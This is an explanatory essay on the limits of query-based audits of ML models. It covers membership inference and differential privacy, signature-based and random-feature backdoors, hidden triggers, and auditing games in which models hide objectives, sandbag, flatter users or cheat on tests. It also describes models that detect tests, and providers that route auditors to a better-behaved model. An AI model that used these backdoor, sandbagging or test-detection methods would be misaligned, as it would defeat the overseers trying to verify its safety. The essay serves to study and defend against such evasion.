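Model inversion works backwards from an answer to an input. The querier picks a class, starts with an image, and keeps adjusting it to raise the model's score for that class, much as in a search for an adversarial example. The method has produced recognisable portraits of people in a face-recognition model's training data.

Shokri and colleagues point out that such a portrait is closer to an average of the photographs in a class than to any one of them, although it looks like a recovered photograph. In that model, each class held photographs of only one person, so their average resembled that person's face. When Shokri and colleagues inverted a CIFAR-10 classifier, whose classes contain many different aeroplanes or cats, they got unrecognisable blurs.

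If income and debt in the original loan scorer can each range from 0 to 2, the highest-scoring input is an income of 2 and a debt of 0. The bank may never have had such a customer. The result describes what the model associates with repayment, and any training data that led to the same formula would produce it.

Another form of inversion uses a model's output to infer a hidden part of someone's input. In one study, researchers guessed patients' genetic traits using a model that recommends drug doses. Their accuracy differed by only 4% between patients who were in the training data and those who weren't, because the link between the gene and the dose holds for everyone. The guess may still invade a patient's privacy, but leaving that patient's record out of training would have done little to prevent it.

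Some models contain training records. Kernel logistic regression, a type of classifier, stores a few training examples among its parameters, so a querier who extracts the parameters also gets those examples.

### Limiting what one record can change

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. Let T be a training method that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

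Pr[T(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A limit on membership inference follows directly. Take any test, however clever, and let S be the set of models for which it answers "member". If D contains the record and D′ doesn't, the probability on the left is the true-positive rate and the one on the right is the false-positive rate, so

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ

If a model is trained with differential privacy at ε = 1 and δ = 0, no test with a false-positive rate of 1% can identify more than about 2.7% of the training set's members. This limit applies even if the weights are published, so it also holds for any number of queries to the finished model, because the answers can't reveal more about the data than the model itself does.

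The protection weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 5, e^ε is about 148, so at a false-positive rate of 1% the formula allows an attacker to find every member. Values of ε also add up. If a bank retrains on the same customers every month with ε = 1, the total after a year is 12, and for a customer with ten records in the data, ε is ten times the stated value.

Differential privacy protects secrets well if they appear only once in the training data. If a model trained without a customer's nine-digit account number would guess it with a probability of one in a billion, training on the number with ε = 1 can raise that probability to at most about 2.7 in a billion. Differential privacy protects well-known text much less. Under a bound that Liu and colleagues cite, a model that would produce a passage 30% of the time without training on it could produce it 54% of the time after training on it. Differential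 privacy also doesn't hide conclusions about whole groups, since these hardly depend on any one person's data.

The randomness that hides one record also makes the model less accurate. Suppose the bank counts how many of 100 customers in some group defaulted, and adds the standard amount of random noise before using the figure. With ε = 1, the default rate is typically off by about 1.4 percentage points, and with ε = 0.1 by about 14. For a group of 10,000 customers, the errors are a hundredth as large. Training a neural network this way requires adding noise at many steps and capping how far each example can move the parameters. Shokri and colleagues warned that small values of ε may significantly reduce a model's accuracy.

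Differential privacy reduces a model's accuracy most on rare cases. Carlini and colleagues cite work by Feldman suggesting that a model may need to memorise some examples to be as accurate as possible. If only one borrower in the data has an unusual kind of income, the model can learn about such borrowers only from that record, and differential privacy limits how much the model can learn from any single record.

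## What testing through queries cannot establish

Rare faults are also hard to find by testing a finished model. By the earlier formula for random tests, an evaluator needs about 3/e independent tests to have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects a fraction e of inputs. If the fault affects one input in a million, that is about three million tests, or 4.6 million for a 99% chance. An evaluator who runs 10,000 tests has about a 1% chance of finding this fault, but a service that answers 100 million requests a day will produce it about 100 times daily.

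The same formula limits what a clean result can show. If 10,000 independent tests find no fault, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At 100 million requests a day, that allows up to 30,000 failures daily. The evaluator can usually claim less than this, because a hundred rewordings of one question aren't a hundred independent tests. An automated grader that detects only half the failures also doubles the number of tests needed to support the same claim.

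Testers can find a rare fault with far fewer tests if they know where to look. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that developers test on data with very little snow and then sell to someone in a snowy region. Suppose one test trip in 1,000 is snowy, and the car fails on one snowy trip in 1,000. Random testing would need three million trips to find the fault. Testing only in snow would need 3,000, but the tester would first have to suspect that snow is a problem.

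### Faults that are rare in testing and common in use

In a single-author preprint, Srivastava examines how wrong an evaluator can be when nobody suspects the condition that makes a model harmful. This hidden trigger occurs in at most a fraction ε of test inputs and at least a fraction δ of inputs in real use. The model gives the same answers as a safe one unless the trigger is present, in which case the average harm rises by L, on a scale from 0 to 1.

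For an evaluator who draws m test inputs at random, the average error in the estimated harm is at least

(δL/4)·(1 − ε)ᵐ

for either the safe model or the unsafe one. Suppose the trigger occurs on one test input in 10,000 but on half of all inputs in use, and always causes the maximum harm. After 1,000 tests, there is a 90% chance that the evaluator has seen nothing unusual. The true harm is 0 for the safe model and 0.5 for the unsafe one, and the evaluator has to give the same estimate for both. The formula puts the error at 0.11 or more. It is a cautious figure, since even the best compromise, 0.25, would be off by 0.25 either way.

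An evaluator who can choose each input after seeing earlier answers might hope to do better. Srivastava rules this out for one artificial family of models. Each model scrambles its input into a number between 0 and 1 and misbehaves if the number is below ε. Every new query then has the same chance of hitting the trigger, whatever the evaluator has learned so far. The minimum error in this case is

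(εL/4)·(1 − mε)

which contains ε where the earlier formula had δ. With the same figures as before, it comes to about 0.00002. The scrambling spreads the triggers evenly over all inputs, so they are as rare in use as in testing, and an evaluator who misses them hasn't missed much. This result shows that clever querying may not find a trigger. It doesn't show that clever querying will badly misjudge the harm.

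Srivastava uses cryptography to make the trigger common in use as well. The model's input is a pair (x, π), and the model misbehaves when f(π) = x, where f is a function that only someone with a secret can reverse. People who use the deployed model know the secret and always send matching pairs, while an evaluator's random pairs practically never match. The proof requires that the evaluator can't compute f in either direction. An evaluator who could compute f(π) could pick any π, calculate x, and set off the trigger.

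Srivastava also claims that inspecting the model's internals gets around these limits, but the comparison is unfair because only the white-box evaluator in the theorem receives samples of inputs from real use. With those samples, queries would be enough. If the evaluator can see the harm in the output, estimating the average harm to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 185 answers. The white-box theorem requires about 9,900 samples, and Srivastava corrects its bound partway through the proof. Evaluators should get inputs from real use, whether or not they have the weights.

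Srivastava acknowledges that these are worst-case models and that ordinary training may not produce anything like them. The random-sampling bound is the most relevant to practice because it requires only a difference between testing and use, not cryptography. A model that can detect tests would create this difference. Its trigger would be the absence of a test, so ε would be close to 0 and δ close to 1, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't help.

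### A backdoor hidden behind a signature

A dishonest developer can hide a backdoor in a model so that no efficient querier will find it, even one who knows how the scheme works. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company's backdoor lets it change the classifier's decision on any application by altering a few unimportant digits, such as the last digits of the requested amount. The company can then sell this service to applicants.

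The construction uses digital signatures. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can calculate for a given message, though anyone with the matching public key can check it. The backdoor works like this:

1. The company treats each application as two parts, a message m (the meaningful details) and a string z (the unimportant digits).
2. Alongside the ordinary classifier, the model checks whether z is a valid signature of m.
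3. If it isn't, the model returns the ordinary decision. If it is, the model returns whatever decision the company wants.
4. For a paying applicant, the company signs m with its secret key and puts the signature in place of z.

To find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, the bank would have to forge a signature. Cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can do this, so the bank could compare the two models for years without finding a difference. The altered model is also just as accurate on ordinary applications. It resembles the combination lock described earlier, except that each applicant has a different combination, so learning one applicant's combination doesn't help anyone else.

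Reading the weights might reveal the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues make no effort to hide. But someone who found the check still couldn't produce an input that passes it, because the model contains only the public key. Srivastava's trigger would not have this protection.

### When the weights don't show the backdoor

For some training methods, even the weights don't reveal that a backdoor exists. One is random Fourier features, in which the classifier computes

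sign( Σ wᵢ·cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

The developer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random, and training adjusts only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest developer draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, chosen so that adding a secret vector k to the input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Each cosine then changes sign, for example from 0.81 to about −0.81, so the sum also changes sign and the model's answer changes from "refuse" to "approve".

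Telling the developer's rigged random numbers from truly random ones would require solving problems whose difficulty modern encryption relies on. The developer can otherwise follow the agreed method exactly, so a client who demanded proof that the right algorithm was run on the right data would still get a model with a backdoor, unless the proof also covered the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar backdoor for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

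*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that these white-box results apply only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, whereas nobody can write down the distribution of a pre-trained model's weights. The secret vector is also the same for every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can work out the vector and use it.

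Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) raise a more damaging objection to the Fourier construction in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Anyone can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as the backdoor's without knowing the secret, so the secret gives the developer no advantage.

One backdoor for deep networks gives its owner a real advantage. It makes two different inputs produce almost the same output, which could let someone disguise one item as another. Honest and backdoored models are so alike statistically that even unlimited computing power would hardly help to tell them apart. However, the backdoor requires a network whose first layer is a random matrix that training never changes, whose later layers do not stretch or shrink differences too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers. Other researchers have planted undetectable backdoors in much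 more general networks, including language models, using a form of program obfuscation, but this method is still far too slow for practical use.

A company therefore can't use these proofs to hide a backdoor in a conventionally trained language model from anyone who has the weights. The digital-signature result is much broader because it covers every classifier, and it rules out any audit that tries to certify the absence of backdoors from queries alone.

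### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A bank may not need to know whether its model has a backdoor if it can make any backdoor harmless. The method in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) does this without ever sending the suspicious input to the model. It queries the model on other inputs and works out the answer from the results.

Suppose the bank's partner can see the weighted sum inside the loan scorer, 2·income − 3·debt + 0.5, and wants the value for an applicant at (1, 1) whose last digits may contain a signature. The partner picks three ordinary-looking applicants such that the first plus the second minus the third equals (1, 1):

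| Query (income, debt) | Weighted sum | Used as |
|---|---|---|
| (1.4, 0.3) | 2.4 | Add |
| (0.2, 0.9) | −1.8 | Add |
| (0.6, 0.2) | 1.1 | Subtract |

The result is 2.4 − 1.8 − 1.1 = −0.5, the correct value for (1, 1). If the model is accurate in general, a backdoor can affect only a small share of inputs, so three random inputs will probably miss it. Repeating the calculation with other applicants and combining the results makes a mistake even less likely. The real method has to choose queries that each look like a typical applicant but together determine the answer.

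This works because the score follows a straight-line formula. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results when the true answers are close to a polynomial, or to a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. Their results hold for any model, even one its developer designed maliciously, but they require some knowledge of the task. For language models, nobody knows a formula that links the right answer to one question with the right answers to three random others.

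The 2022 paper had suggested the simpler defence of adding random noise to the input and averaging the answers. This needs no formula, but a developer who knows how much noise to expect can corrupt every nearby input.

Many backdoors get into a model through poisoned training data, meaning examples that teach it to misbehave on certain inputs. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a different reason for reassurance about these backdoors. The model has to learn from examples which inputs are triggers, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it by poisoning either.

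Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the secret made the rule as hard as a cryptographic problem. The argument doesn't cover signature checks or doctored random numbers, which don't enter through the training labels. It also assumes that the defender already has a representative set of triggered inputs, which an auditor who relies on queries usually doesn't have.

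### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. One of their reasons is that there are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses shape the result. Moore's theorem also implies that no finite set of queries can guarantee how a model will behave on other inputs without further assumptions, so queries can reveal faults but can't show that there are none.

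The rest of the argument for more access concerns what auditors could do with it. With gradients, they can search for failures directly, which worked much better than queries against the defended image classifiers described earlier. If they can train the model further, they can check for dormant abilities. Developers often train a model not to use harmful knowledge, but a little more training can undo this. With the developer's documents and data, auditors can trace a fault to its cause and avoid repeating the developer's tests.

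Casper and colleagues also expect activations to provide reassurance that queries can't. Their example is a model that may flatter its users' political views. An auditor with only queries can collect answers and look for flattery. If an auditor with access to activations found no trace in them of whether the user was conservative or liberal, the model could hardly be adjusting its answers to suit. This reasoning is sound, but white-box evidence of safety is still hard to get. A capable language model is likely to represent such an obvious fact about its user, and finding it in the activations wouldn't prove that the model flatters anyone.

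*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box audits as the necessary minimum. Queries provide evidence of how a particular system behaves, they work whatever is inside the model, and they let auditors look for problems before anyone is harmed. Documents or weights alone don't replace these advantages. Neither of the two papers argues that auditors should do without queries. They differ on when queries are enough, which experiments could partly answer.

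### What happened when auditors had different tools

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the scoring system used to train it, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the one limited to queries failed. This suggests that deeper access helps, but it can't show how much the weights themselves contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data and only one team worked without either.

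Another 2025 exercise, by Taylor and colleagues, dealt with sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Black-box access wasn't enough to identify the sandbagging models. One would expect this if a strong model imitates a weak one well, because its answers then look like a weak model's.

Human teams can play such a game only once, since afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and tested many more models. The researchers gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to admit it. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most tests also had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it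 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Extra tool | Access | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Queries | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes many varied inputs (three versions) | Queries | 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% |
| A collection of ready-made test conversations | Queries | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

The best tools needed only queries, and no white-box tool matched them. White-box tools did help with one group of models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. These models had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing. For models with the stronger training, white-box tools made the agent slightly worse.

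White-box tools helped the agent find some behaviours but not others. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the agent noticed this in 1 of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model. It noticed the bias in 8 runs with a tool that identifies features in the activations, in 14 with a tool that describes activations in words, and in 15 with each of two helper-model tools. Another behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find it, but with a helper-model tool the agent did so in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

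This agent used its extra access badly, although such access should never make a perfect auditor worse. Models altered to be more honest often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. In another case, the activations pointed to competitive programming, where the model was cheating on tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. A more capable agent might do better with the same tools.

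The comparison also favours queries in two ways. Some of the best tools needed more control over the input format than an ordinary chat service allows. The researchers had also put each behaviour into the model with brief extra training, and a fault that developed gradually during normal training might be harder to find. Even on these models, the agent often failed. Its average success rate across tools was 22.2% on the models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing.

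These exercises support giving auditors more access, but they do not justify assuming that more access produces a better audit. A well-organised set of queries may be the best use of an auditor's time when the behaviour shows up in ordinary answers, but queries alone may not reveal an ability that a model hides.

### When the provider treats the auditor differently

In all these exercises, the auditor assumes that the model being queried is the one customers use. A provider that recognises an audit could send the auditor's queries to a better-behaved model, much as a reseller can substitute a cheaper model for the advertised one. It could also keep the same model and correct only the answers the auditor will see. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the tests in advance can adjust a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

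Suppose an auditor wants to compare the bank's approval rates for two groups of 1,000 customers each. If the bank is honest, a random sample of 400 from each group estimates the difference with a standard error of at most about 3.5 percentage points. If the bank recognises the queries, it can approve both samples at the same rate and treat the other 600 customers in each group as it likes. The true difference could then be as large as 60 points in either direction and still be consistent with every answer the auditor received.

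An auditor can guard against this by making enough queries that every model consistent with the answers has nearly the same difference in approval rates. If the bank's model can be any function, the auditor has to query it on 950 of the 1,000 people in each group, or 1,900 in total, to guarantee the difference to within 5 points. If the auditor knows that the bank applies one income cutoff to each group, chosen from the 1,024 levels in the earlier example, 20 queries are enough to determine both cutoffs and therefore every decision. The auditor can't learn from queries that the bank uses cutoffs, but a brief look at the code could reveal it and eliminate nearly all of the queries.

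The guarantee still fails if the bank uses a different model afterwards. The auditor can check for this by asking customers what decisions they received. If the bank's answers to the auditor differ from the real decisions for 10% of customers, checking about 30 random customers would reveal at least one mismatch with 95% probability, by the same 3/e rule as before. Manipulation large enough to matter is therefore quite easy to catch, provided the auditor can reach customers without going through the bank.

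### The access that evaluators can get

European law now allows regulators to request more than query access. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model when a company's documents aren't enough to determine whether it complies, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. The Commission can request access through an API or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can fine a company that refuses. The article doesn't explicitly mention weights, so the depth of an evaluation will depend on what the Commission requests.

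The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to bring in independent evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions, and to give them adequate access. In September 2026, the news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and that OpenAI had pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators could still be limited to queries, so the value of these pledges depends on what they are allowed to inspect and publish.

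Companies have good reason to be careful about sharing weights with auditors. Weights are easy to copy, and a leak would give away a trade secret and let anyone remove the model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues accept this concern but argue that companies can reduce the risk to a level they already tolerate from their own staff. They point out that AI companies regularly hire researchers from competitors, which may spread more secrets than an auditor would.

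Casper and colleagues propose, among other things, the de facto white-box access described at the start. The company could also give auditors a mock model to practise on and then run the finished tests on the real one. The interface needs careful design because some internal numbers reveal the weights almost as directly as a copy would, as gradient queries showed for small networks. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest letting a company object to particular requests and having someone else decide.

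Auditors who need unrestricted access could work in a secure room at the company. Nuclear inspection is a precedent, and the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to do it. Financial auditors already work under confidentiality agreements and rules against conflicts of interest, with legal penalties for breaking them. On-site work is expensive and slow, but a company needs to arrange it only for a few auditors and its most capable models.

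Auditors also need confidentiality, because if they run their tests on the company's servers, the company can record the tests and train its next model to pass them. A secure room on the company's premises has the same weakness unless the auditors control the computers in it. An agreement that protects the weights should therefore also bar the company from keeping the tests or training on them.
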